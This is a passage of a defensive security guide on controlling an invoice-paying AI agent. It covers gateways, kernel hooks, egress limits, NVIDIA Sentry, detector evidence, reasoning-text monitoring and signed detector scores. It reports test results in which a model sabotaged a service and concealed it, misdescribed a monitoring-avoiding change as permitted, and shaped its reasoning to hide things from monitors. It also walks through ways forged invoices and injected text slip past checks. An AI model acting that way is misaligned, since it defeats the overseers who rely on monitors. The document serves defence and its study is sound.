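The kernel position covers 13 paths in principle, but in the measured run ActPlane checked seven actions and missed eight. It missed all seven tool calls because it had no kernel hooks for that kind of traffic, and it missed one network message because of a gap noted in its documentation. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that the researchers named. A company that buys a kernel control therefore needs to know which kernel operations it intercepts.

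ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the hooks missed, but it missed the seven tool calls that the hooks checked. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't test that combination. These results support their recommendation to combine controls at different layers.

The evidence for the full table is weaker than for these runs. Eleven of the 15 paths were not in the workload, so most of the cells come from the analysis alone. The researchers also compiled the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and they don't prove that it is complete. The gateway counts, however, were the same on two harnesses and on two types of processor.

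"Checked" also includes actions that were decided wrongly, because it means only that the action crossed a point where a control could evaluate it. If the company's gate has no payee list and the detector gives the forged invoice a low score, the gate will check the $50,000 payment and allow it, and Guardscope would count that as coverage.

Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products, mostly from source code and documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and very few products worked at the kernel level. A company that buys an agent security product is therefore likely to get one of the narrower designs.

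### Closing paths the gate cannot inspect

The company doesn't have to inspect every path if it can make the dangerous ones useless. It can block the invoice agent's outgoing network connections and keep the bank credentials where only the gate can use them.

Under a default-deny rule for network egress (traffic leaving a machine), a firewall outside the agent's control blocks every connection except those on a short list. The invoice agent might be able to reach the mailbox, the model and the gate, but not the bank. The shell command then fails whatever it contains, so nobody has to judge whether the script looks suspicious. Tran and colleagues would go further and give each task a permission that names the destination, type of data and purpose, and that the company could later revoke.

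Exceptions to an egress rule can let requests get around it. If the shell can reach a general web proxy, it may be able to reach the bank through that proxy. If the firewall lets another program on the same machine out, that program could also relay the request, which is why the guardscope table still shows local helpers as missed when direct connections are blocked. Khan's gate relies on the kernel to force network traffic through it, but shared files, shared memory and messages between local programs need separate restrictions.

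Holding the credentials at the gate protects the money even if the shell finds a route to the bank, because the bank will refuse a payment without valid credentials. For this to work, the company has to remove every old copy of the credentials, including copies in configuration files, logs and e-mails. Replacing the credentials after moving them there is safer, because any overlooked copy then stops working. The company could also ask the bank to accept instructions only from the gate's network address.

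NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists missing egress controls and secrets stored in plain text among four failures that the company's security testers kept finding over six months. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends default-deny egress and a credential proxy, a program that keeps secrets out of the agent's process and supplies them when a request needs them.

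A credential proxy works as a gate only if it also checks the payee, the amount and the score. If it adds the bank credentials to any request addressed to the bank without these checks, the shell can send the forged payment through it even though the shell never sees the password. Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief who finds them a week later, but an agent that holds valid ones for five minutes still has time to make a payment.

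In the invoice case, the company should therefore give the bank credentials only to the gate and block the agent's machine from reaching the bank. Each measure still stops the agent's shell if the other fails, for example because somebody leaves a password in a log file or adds a careless exception to the firewall. The $50,000 can then leave without a check only if both fail or the agent finds another way to use the company's authority, such as using a browser in which a clerk is still logged in to the bank or e-mailing the clerk to ask for the payment. Neither route goes through the gate, so the company should also keep clerks' browser sessions off the agent's machine and have clerks confirm payment requests with the supplier.

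Restricting an agent to a short list of destinations is impractical if it needs wide network access. *Kairos* (2026) describes a way to control everything that such an agent sends out. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine and can reach the working files, the network and the user only through a monitor outside it. A payment would reach this monitor in the same form whether the agent made it with a tool call or with a script it wrote. A proxy decrypts the network traffic so that the monitor can read the contents as well as the address. The monitor can hold back an action and undo changes to files, although this wouldn't recover money already sent to a forger.

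*Kairos* also relies partly on matching values, which misses values that the agent has transformed and can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one. Routing every action through the monitor solves the placement problem, but deciding which actions to allow is still difficult.

### NVIDIA Sentry as the hardware case

NVIDIA's Sentry runs monitoring and enforcement on a separate processor from the agents. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) covered its announcement in September, and NVIDIA published a fuller account on 21 October. Sentry runs on the BlueField-4 data processing unit, a card that handles network traffic with its own processors. The agents run on NVIDIA's Vera processors inside OpenShell, software that restricts which files, networks and other resources they can use.

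*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) says that the card sits on the machine's only path to the language model, so Sentry can inspect what passes between the agent and the model without relying on the agent's own report. A component called DOCA Tower is a proxy for the agent's network traffic. According to the post's AI-generated summary, Tower decrypts this traffic and checks requests against written rules, and another component, DOCA Argus, reads the memory of the environment where the agent runs. Other AI models can classify the agent's communications and look for changes in its behaviour. If Sentry finds a violation, it can cut the agent off.

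Like Livewire, Sentry inspects the system from outside, but it runs on its own hardware card. An agent that escapes OpenShell or takes over the host's operating system should therefore be unable to switch Sentry off. But the company that operates the card writes the rules, and anyone with administrative control of the card can change them.

For the invoice agent, the connection to the bank matters more than the connection to the model. Sentry could stop the shell's direct payment if the connection to the bank passed through the card and a rule forbade it. A payment through the approved tool is harder to stop because the request would go to a permitted destination. Sentry would need a rule about payees or a detector that recognised the forged invoice. A buyer should ask which connections pass through the card and whether the card can read their contents.

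No independent tests support NVIDIA's performance claims for Sentry. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports the company's claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds, and that running it on the card can increase the number of agents a system supports by up to 20%. NVIDIA also claims that the security software under Sentry detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "software-only agentless approaches". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that the company had given few details about the containment claim. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity, and points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that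 monitors them.

NVIDIA has reported a test of OpenShell, the software layer, in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The test was small and NVIDIA ran it itself, but it is an example of a separate check catching a reviewer's mistake. It provides no evidence about Sentry's speed or accuracy.

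Even if the millisecond figure is right, it measures how quickly Sentry can contain an agent after a violation, and the bank may have accepted the payment by then.

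## Choosing what the detector reads

Every payment has to pass the gate. If no hard rule decides whether to stop a payment, the gate relies on the detector's score. The agent produces much of the evidence behind that score, and if a forged invoice has misled the agent, its account of the payment may be wrong too.

### From the agent's own account to the bank's receipt

The table lists six sources of evidence, starting with the one the agent can shape most.

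| Source | How far the agent can shape it | What it shows about the $50,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons and reasoning text | The agent writes all of it | The agent's explanation for the payment |
| The agent's own logs | The agent can leave out or misreport a step, and can edit old entries if it can write to the file | The steps the agent reports |
| Tool-call arguments | The agent chooses them, but the gate and the bank act on the same values | The account, the amount and the reference |
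| Gateway records | The agent chooses what to send but cannot edit the record | Which request arrived, when, and how the gate answered |
| Kernel events | The agent causes them but cannot change them without administrator rights | Which program ran and which address it contacted |
| Receipts from outside systems | The agent cannot change the bank's records | Whether the money moved, and to which account |

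Tool-call arguments are more reliable than the agent's prose, although the agent writes both. The bank sends money to the account number in the call, even if the agent's prose gives a different one, so the detector and the bank always use the same number. A free-text argument such as the payment reference doesn't affect where the money goes, so the detector should give it no more weight than the agent's explanations.

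Whether gateway records or kernel events rank higher depends on the installation. An attacker with administrator rights on the agent's machine can switch off its kernel monitoring, but a gateway on another machine still keeps its records.

Evidence that the agent can't easily influence is often harder to interpret. The agent's explanation might mention the supplier, the due date and the reason for the new account, while a kernel event shows only that a program connected to an address. Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, found about seven processes in the kernel for every action an agent wrote in its log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. The kernel record is more detailed, but somebody still has to work out which of the seven processes made the payment. The bank's receipt is easy to interpret and independent of the agent, but it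 arrives after the money has gone.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much worse a detector performs when it ignores content. The attacked sessions contained manipulated tool arguments, manipulated responses or both. A detector that received only each tool's name, the response length and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments reached an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Given the text of the arguments and responses, the same type of detector reached 0.89 and a simpler classifier reached 0.975.

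Zavrak tested the detectors on tasks that were not in the training data. When the data was split at random instead, the detector that didn't read content appeared to reach 0.90, largely because it had learned which tools went with which task. The advantage of reading content may still be overstated. All the attacks targeted one language model while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that model's output. It still makes sense that content would help with the invoice agent, because a forged payment uses the same tool as an honest one and gets much the same response from the bank. The detector has to see the account number to tell them apart.

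Sometimes the fact that makes an action a violation appears nowhere in what the agent reads or writes. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, wrote 60 cases in which an agent would break a company rule with no sign of it in the text. In one, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but the folder contains a file restricted to managers and the personnel department. Each of five models broke the rule in at least 54 of the 60 cases. On these and 60 matching safe cases, a check that searched the content for patterns was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a system that also consulted the organisation's records of people, documents and permissions. Wu and Gong supplied those records themselves and call the conditions favourable, so a company with messy supplier records should expect lower accuracy.

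For the invoice agent, the equivalent record is the account number already in the supplier file, which is reliable as long as the agent can't write to that file.

### When the records disagree

Brömme gives a case in which an agent reports that a privileged tool call failed, although the gateway recorded sending it and the outside system recorded receiving it. Suppose the invoice agent reports that the $50,000 payment failed, but the gate and the bank both recorded it. A detector that relied on the agent's report might treat a second $50,000 payment as an ordinary retry.

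When sources disagree, Brömme's design, A-IDS, follows a written rule that specifies in advance which sources count for each kind of event, rather than taking a majority vote. If the rule accepts the gate's record together with the bank's receipt, the payment counts as observed, and the agent's contrary report produces a separate finding of conflicting evidence. If no rule covers the dispute, the status of the payment remains unknown. The conflict finding doesn't identify the cause. The agent may have concealed the payment or never received the confirmation.

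When the detector finds no record of the clerk's telephone call to the supplier, A-IDS classes the call as "unobserved" only if the call log was working at the time. Otherwise it classes the call as "unknown". Even "unobserved" doesn't prove that the clerk failed to call, because the clerk may have used a mobile phone.

The bank's receipt also has to reach the detector without passing through the agent, so the gate should collect it directly from the bank. If the agent downloads the receipt and saves it in the session record, the receipt is no more reliable than the agent's own log. The receipt arrives too late for the gate to block the first payment, but the gate can use it to block the retry.

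### What each kind of detector can score

The simplest detectors search for fixed patterns, such as known phrases or conditions like an e-mail mentioning new bank details. They usually return either a yes/no answer or a count of matches. They are fast and easy to test, but they miss a forger who words the e-mail differently.

A statistical baseline compares a number with its past values. The number can be how often the agent pays, how much it pays or how many tools it uses in a session. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a method called CUSUM, which adds up small departures from the expected value until the total crosses a limit. This can reveal drift too slow to show in any single step, such as invoices that grow a little each week. The system uses a language model only for cases that need a closer look.

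Sequence models learn the order in which events normally occur. Some predict the next event and give a high score to any event with a low predicted probability. *PrefixGuard* (2026) scores every step of a session as it happens without calling a language model. According to *TrajAD* (2026), filters that look at one tool call at a time miss faults in the sequence, such as endless loops and redundant actions. A sequence model could give the invoice agent a high score for paying without first looking up the supplier, but it would give a low score if the agent processed the forged invoice in the usual order.

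A language-model judge reads the task and the agent's actions and assesses whether the actions fit the task. It can score an action unlike anything in past data, but each check requires a model call, and the judge may read text that an attacker wrote.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, compared several trained detectors with a language-model judge. The trained detectors worked well on unfamiliar tasks but not with unfamiliar tools. The ranking of the detectors reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools from the training data. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this. But no detector trained on one benchmark of agent sessions did better than guessing on a second one, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. One of these types of detector had reached 0.996 when trained and tested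 on the second benchmark.

The judge, a published prompt called AlignmentCheck, had no training on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the second. It received the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results. Even when a detector's AUROC is high, most of its alerts can still be wrong. If 2% of sessions contained a hijacked agent, fewer than one in ten of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be correct when it runs on an open model. All these detectors scored finished sessions, so the figures apply to an audit, not to a gate that has to decide before a payment is made.

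A company should therefore be wary of a detector that a vendor trained on somebody else's agents, and should test it on its own agents. AlignmentCheck has a different weakness in the invoice case. It checks whether the agent is pursuing a goal the user did not set, and the user did ask the agent to pay invoices. Without the supplier's records, it would probably pass a plausible forged invoice.

### A baseline score for the forged invoice

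A baseline for the invoice agent can start from 90 days of bank statements. Suppose the real supplier sent 12 bills over those 90 days, each between $2,100 and $6,400. The company made 320 payments in the same period, 10 of them to accounts it had never paid before.

The detector first estimates how unusual the amount is. None of the 12 earlier bills was as large as $50,000, so counting the new bill, 1 in 13 is at least this large. The detector then estimates how unusual the account is. Ten payments in 320, or 1 in 32, went to a new account.

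Next it converts each fraction into a measure of surprise, the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the fraction. This gives 3.70 for the amount and 5.00 for the account, a total of 8.70. The designer has chosen to divide the total by 10 and cap the result at 1, so the score is 0.87. The same calculation gives very different scores for other bills:

| Payment | Surprise from the amount | Surprise from the account | Score |
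|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to a new account | 1 in 13: 3.70 | 1 in 32: 5.00 | 0.87 |
| $5,000 to a new account, with 4 of the 12 earlier bills at least as large | 5 in 13: 1.38 | 1 in 32: 5.00 | 0.64 |
| $4,000 to a known account, with 6 of the 12 earlier bills at least as large | 7 in 13: 0.89 | 31 in 32: 0.05 | 0.09 |

If the threshold for holding a payment is 0.5, asking for only $5,000 does not help the forger, because a new account alone reaches the threshold. The gate will also hold every honest first payment, about ten in 90 days, but a clerk can manage that many.

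A real supplier who changes banks and sends one unusually large bill would get the same 0.87. The calculation also treats the amount and the account as unrelated, so it exaggerates how unusual the combination is if first bills to new accounts tend to be large.

Twelve bills are also too few to show how rare a $50,000 bill is, so a $6,500 bill would get the same score. Counting standard deviations from the average would separate the two amounts, but it can give the larger bill a huge score without any past data on bills of that size. Ninety days is too short to cover yearly bills, so an annual insurance premium will look unusual every time.

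The company needs the history before it switches the detector on. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, a guide to monitoring groups of agents, warns that detection without a baseline produces too many false alarms or misses problems, and recommends collecting the measurements during normal operation. The invoice detector should take these measurements from the bank's statements, since the agent could have left payments out of its own log.

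### Hostile text in permitted content

This baseline reads only an amount and an account number, which gives a forger few ways to influence it. A language-model judge reads sentences, some of which the forger may have written. A one-way link from the agent to the detector doesn't keep them out, because the supplier's e-mail is part of the record the link is meant to carry.

A detector that reads no text can still use input that an attacker controls. For example, several detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested used the length of tool results, which an attacker can change by writing a longer or shorter e-mail.

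The first defence is to withhold the agent's explanations, so that a misled agent cannot pass on the forger's arguments in its own words. The second is to normalise the input. Ordinary code can extract the account number, amount, currency and sender's address into fixed fields, remove hidden characters and reject values in the wrong format. The judge then receives much less free text. But normalising can discard evidence. Zavrak's detector keeps only the first 512 characters of each text, so it misses anything later.

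The third defence is to give the detector no tools that can take actions, which limits the damage if hostile text gets through. The score can still be wrong, so the gate should never treat the detector's reading of the agent's text as independent confirmation. Brömme applies this rule to any classifier that processes content from the system it monitors. If the agent and the judge both accept a claim in the e-mail that the supplier has changed banks, the e-mail is still the company's only evidence. A clerk can get a second source by telephoning the supplier on a number already on file.

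### A classifier that never receives the agent's prose

Anthropic built this kind of restriction into Claude Code's auto mode. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results, which may contain hostile text. Anthropic also withholds the agent's messages, because the agent might give a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action.

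Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results, which made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced the decision. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had clearly requested. The user's messages are therefore worth including, at least when the user is trustworthy.

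The classifier works in two stages, which make different mistakes. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first flags.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
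| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier noticed the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised the action. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different.

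In a later study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Still, the result suggests that a classifier with limited input can do better than a person clicking through a long series of requests.

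Without tool results, a classifier can't check where the agent got its information. If the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job number in a query or invented it. This matters a great deal for invoices, where the classifier can't tell whether an account number came from the supplier file or from that morning's e-mail.

The company can fix this without showing the classifier the e-mail. Ordinary code can look up the account and add a short fact to the input, such as "account not in supplier file". After the safety firm Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, Anthropic made a similar change. It gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

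### Reasoning text as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. This text, often called the chain of thought, may reveal a motive that isn't visible in the action. For example, an invoice agent following an injected instruction might write that an e-mail told it to skip checking the bank details. But if a forged invoice had fooled the agent, its reasoning would be sincere and would look innocent.

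*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for relying on a model's chain of thought. The model must need to write out its reasoning for complex tasks, and the text must be readable and match the computation that produced the action. A monitor must also be able to detect harmful behaviour in the text, and do better with the text than with the actions alone.

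The third condition often fails. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

Recent evidence suggests that reasoning text is becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares a monitor that reads the reasoning but not the actions, one that reads the actions but not the reasoning, and one that reads both.

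When nobody had told Astra to hide anything, the monitors that could read its reasoning still did substantially better overall than the one that saw only its actions. But the reasoning-only monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, and the monitor that read everything generally did worse too. Astra tended to write shorter reasoning that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost none. The action-only monitor did better on Astra than on its predecessor, partly because Astra acknowledged more of what had influenced its final answers when giving them, and partly because it hid stolen figures more clumsily in one test.

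OpenAI also measured how well each model could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide what a monitor is meant to detect.

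In another test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a company service and conceal it. Monitors that could see Astra's actions caught far more of the sabotage than the monitor that saw only its reasoning, and a monitor that read everything and flagged even weak suspicions missed almost nothing. In one case, though, Astra said that a change that avoided monitoring was a permitted test, and a monitor with full access accepted this description. Anthropic's classifier avoids this risk by not reading the agent's prose.

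OpenAI notes that most of its worrying results come from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and it considers Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. Davies and Bearman also report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier Google DeepMind models, although its reasoning was still legible. They report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its own most powerful models.

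Reasoning text is still worth reading where it is available. OpenAI believes its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, had it been running. But the detector should use the text only to raise the score, as it can when the invoice agent writes that it is skipping a check. A statement that the payment is routine should leave the score unchanged, because a misled agent would write the same thing.

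A company can run two detectors, one that doesn't see the agent's prose and another that reads its reasoning and can only raise the alarm. The company may not be able to get the reasoning, since developers may withhold it, for example to keep competitors from training models on it. An invoice detector should therefore be able to score a payment from the tool call, the supplier file and the bank's statements alone.

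## Designing the message from detector to gate

The detector has scored the $50,000 payment at 0.87, and the gate is holding the payment until it receives that score. The gate could not determine from the number alone which payment it referred to, who had sent it or what it measured. The signal message therefore needs several more fields, all simple enough for a short program to check.

### The fields and what fails without them

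| Field | Value for the forged invoice | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | payment-7731 | One score could release two identical payments |
| Hash of the arguments | A fingerprint of the payment call | Somebody can change the account after the detector has scored the payment |
| Session | session-204 | The gate cannot connect the payment with earlier refusals in the same session |
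| Detector and version | invoice-baseline 2.3 | After an upgrade, the gate may apply a threshold chosen for the old version |
| What the score measures | Unusualness from 0 to 1, not calibrated | A clerk may read 0.87 as an 87% chance of fraud |
| Score | 0.87 | The gate has to treat the payment as unscored |
| Reason codes | NEW_ACCOUNT, AMOUNT_ABOVE_HISTORY | The clerk does not know what to check |
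| Evidence reference | record-5519 | Nobody can find out later how the detector reached the score |
| Detector health | All sources available | A low score caused by missing data looks like an all-clear |
| Intended gate | payments-live | An attacker can reuse a message meant for a test gate |
| Time of issue | 10:42:07 UTC | If the detector scores the payment twice, the gate cannot tell which score is newer |
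| Expiry | 10:44:07 UTC | An old score stays usable after the facts have changed |
| Signature | Made with the detector's private key | Any program that can reach the gate can send it a low score |

Every field gives an attacker another thing to manipulate, so each should have a fixed format. The reason codes come from a short list, because an attacker could use free text to send their own words to the gate. The evidence reference is a record number rather than a web address, so nobody can use it to make the gate open a page they chose. Only the clerk's screen needs to open the record.

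A common format also lets one gate serve several kinds of agent. The gateway built by Wang and colleagues supervises four coding agents whose records have different formats. An adapter for each agent converts its records into the same strict fields, which include an event identifier, a session identifier, the tool's name and the contents of the call. Any data specific to one agent goes into a separate structure. A company that replaced its invoice agent would have to write a new adapter but could keep the same gate.

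### Binding a score to one payment

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. With a secure function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct a second payment that has the same hash as the first. The gate and the detector can use this in four steps:

1. The gate receives the tool call, gives it an identifier and sends a copy to the detector.
2. The detector scores the copy.
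3. The detector computes the hash of the copy it scored and puts it in the signal message.
4. Just before paying, the gate computes the hash of the call it is about to send to the bank and compares the two.

Suppose the agent proposes a $4,000 payment to a known account, and the detector scores the payment 0.09. While the payment waits, the agent sends a "correction" that replaces the account number with the forger's. The hash no longer matches, so the gate must treat the altered payment as unscored and request a new score. It should also record the mismatch, since an honest agent will rarely change the payee at this point.

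The detector has to compute the hash itself. If it only copied back a hash the gate had sent, a match would not show which payment the detector had scored.

Both programs also have to hash the same bytes. An extra space or a different order of fields changes the hash without changing the payment, so the gate would reject genuine scores. But the two programs can still read identical bytes differently. Tool calls usually travel as JSON, a text format of named fields, and a forger might get the agent to write a call with two fields named "account". If the detector reads the first and the gate reads the second, the hashes match even though the programs have read different account numbers. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard for access requests and decisions, recommends that every name in a JSON object be unique and that numbers stay within a standard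 precision. The gate should reject any call that breaks these rules before sending a copy to the detector.

The hash protects only what the call contains. If the call gives a supplier number and the payment service looks up the bank account afterwards, anyone who edits the supplier's record after the detector scores the call can redirect the money without changing the hash. The gate should therefore look up the account and add it to the call before the detector scores the call.

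### Forged and replayed scores

The detector uses a private key to sign all the other fields, and the gate checks the signature with the matching public key. If the signature covered only the score, an attacker could attach a signed score of 0.09 to any payment.

Gazitt and colleagues point out that encryption in transit protects a direct connection, but not the whole path if a proxy or gateway relays the message. They are discussing the answer that a decision point sends to an enforcement point, but the same problem applies when a detector's score reaches the gate through a relay.

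An attacker who cannot sign a message may still be able to copy one. If the attacker attached the message for the $4,000 payment to the $50,000 payment, neither the identifier nor the hash would match. If the attacker attached it to a second $4,000 payment to the same account, the hash would match but the identifier would not. The gate should also mark each message as used, so that the same message cannot release a payment twice.

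The gate should check the signature, the intended gate, the expiry time, the identifier and the hash before it reads the score. If any check fails, it should treat the payment as unscored.

A valid signature proves where the score came from, but the score may still be wrong. Brömme warns that a compromised monitor can issue a well-formed false finding. For higher assurance, he recommends having people or an outside party check samples of its findings.

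The detector may also send a second score for the same payment, for instance when a database comes back online after a fault. A higher score can safely replace a lower one, but a forger would benefit if a lower score could replace a higher one. In Wang and colleagues' gateway, a language-model reviewer may freely raise the risk assigned by the fixed rules, but needs a separately validated clearance tied to the current event and its effect to lower it. Some findings stay in force even with that clearance. The payment gate could likewise accept a lower score only when it comes with new evidence about this payment, such as a clerk's record that the supplier confirmed the account.

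### Why a bare number is not enough

A low score can mean that the detector checked and found nothing suspicious, or that it could not check. The baseline calculation for the invoice agent shows how easily the two can be confused. The unusual amount contributed 0.37 of the 0.87, and the new account contributed 0.50.

Suppose the supplier's 12 earlier bills fail to load. The new bill is then the only one in the count, so the share of bills at least this large is 1 in 1, and log₂ 1 = 0. The score falls to 0.50. If the list of past accounts also fails to load and the program substitutes zero for the missing figure, the score falls to 0, so the forged payment looks safest when the detector has the least information.

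The health field should therefore list each source and whether the detector could read it. It should also show which checks the detector made, because a source can be working and still lack the relevant fact. For example, a detector that reads only kernel records cannot check the payee. If the detector can't compute a score, it should omit the score rather than send 0, and give a code for the reason.

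A single score can also combine the strength of the evidence with the severity of the harm. The detector may have strong evidence that a $40 payment breaks a company rule, and only weak evidence of a problem with a $50,000 payment. A clerk who sees the same score for both can't tell which needs attention first.

Wang and colleagues' gateway combines six ratings into one score:

S = (w₁₂₃ × max(D1, D2, D3) + w₄ × D4 + w₅ × D5) × (1 + λ × D6/3)

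D1, D2 and D3 measure the danger of the tool, the sensitivity of its target and the danger of the command. The formula uses only the highest of the three, so that one effect is not counted three times. D4 measures recent risk in the session, D5 measures distrust of the agent, and the w terms are weights. D6 measures signs of injected instructions, which raise the total by an amount that depends on λ. A mild action by a distrusted agent can therefore get the same S as a dangerous action by a trusted one. The gateway uses S for audits and to help choose how much review an action needs, but S alone does not determine the verdict.

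For payments, the gate can read the possible loss from the amount in the tool call, so the detector's score only needs to show how suspicious the payment is. For tools whose harm is less obvious, such as one that deletes files, the designer could add a severity field to the message or give the gate a table of tools and their worst effects.

### The A-IDS finding record

Brömme's A-IDS design keeps these matters apart in a structured record called a finding. Each finding compares the available records with one expectation, which is a rule about what ought to happen. Suppose the company requires the supplier to confirm any new account by telephone before the first payment. The finding for the forged invoice might look like this:

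| Part of the finding | Content for the $50,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Window | From the arrival of the e-mail to the payment call |
| Expectation | The supplier confirms the new account by telephone before payment |
| Observation | The e-mail, the payment call and the telephone log |
| Deviation | The log contains no confirmation |
| Origin hypothesis (optional) | The account number came from the e-mail |
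| Support | The records, sources and comparisons that justify the finding |
| Evidence status | Unobserved, with the telephone log working |
| Impact | The company could lose $50,000 |
| Assumptions | Clerks make these calls from office telephones |
| Limitation | The finding does not prove that nobody called |

For the origin hypothesis, Brömme requires an identifiable untrusted source, evidence that its content reached the agent or was spreading towards it, and a path to the deviation that fits the order of events. An e-mail that arrived shortly before the payment is not enough by itself. The detector could also show that the account number appears in the e-mail and then in the tool call, which would support a link but not prove that the e-mail caused the payment.

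Each expectation that is due has one of four states:

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A validated record matches the expectation | A clerk recorded that the supplier confirmed the account |
| Unobserved | No record matches, although the necessary sources could have shown one | The telephone log was working and contains no call |
| Violated | The records establish a contrary condition defined in the policy | A clerk recorded that the supplier did not recognise the account |
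| Unknown | The sources were inadequate or the match remains unresolved | The telephone log was down that morning |

The detector determines the state from two separate checks. It first checks whether a record matches the expectation, and the result can be true, false or unknown. It then checks whether the required sources could have shown the event. Visibility is sufficient only if every required source was active and recording that type of event, with no known gap, and the identities and times in the records are clear enough.

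Brömme also defines a ratio, the number of observed expectations divided by the number due. Suppose four expectations are due before the $50,000 payment. The agent looked up the supplier (observed), the account differs from the one on file (violated), nobody logged a call (unobserved), and the purchasing database is down, so the detector cannot check for an order (unknown). The ratio is 0.25. A payment with one observed expectation and three unknown ones also gets 0.25, although the detector has found nothing wrong with it. Brömme therefore wants the other states reported separately from the ratio.

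Evidence status describes how well the records support the finding, and impact describes the possible consequences. The finding does not model probability. A queue can sort findings by impact and show the evidence status beside each one, so a clerk would see the $50,000 payment near the top even if the evidence were weak.

The gate doesn't need the full finding, so the company can keep it in the evidence store and put its record number in the signal message, perhaps with the state as one more short field. Brömme would also give each finding an identifier, the versions of the monitor and the policy, the time of issue and a status such as provisional, superseded or withdrawn. The company can then revise its interpretation in light of later evidence without deleting the original finding.

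### What existing formats offer

The OpenID Foundation, which publishes digital identity standards, has formats that cover parts of this message. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines an envelope for security events, with fields for the issuer, the recipient, the time of issue, a unique message identifier and a transaction identifier that can connect messages with the same cause.

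*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events that go inside this envelope. One event reports that the risk level of a user, device, session or other entity has changed to LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. If the invoice agent's session looked hijacked, the detector could use this event to warn every service that accepts the agent's requests. But the event has no field for a single action or its arguments, so a HIGH rating for the session would not identify the payment that caused the alarm.

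CAEP recommends including a reason, but the format does not ensure that the reason fits the rating. In the specification's example, a user's risk falls from HIGH to LOW, and the reason is "PASSWORD_FOUND_IN_DATA_BREACH".

The framework also forbids the standard expiry field, to prevent confusion with other kinds of token. A designer can add an expiry field under another name, but receivers must ignore fields they don't recognize, so a gate that doesn't support the new field would accept an old score. According to Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals*, both specifications can no longer be revised, so fields for single actions would have to come from an extension or a new version.

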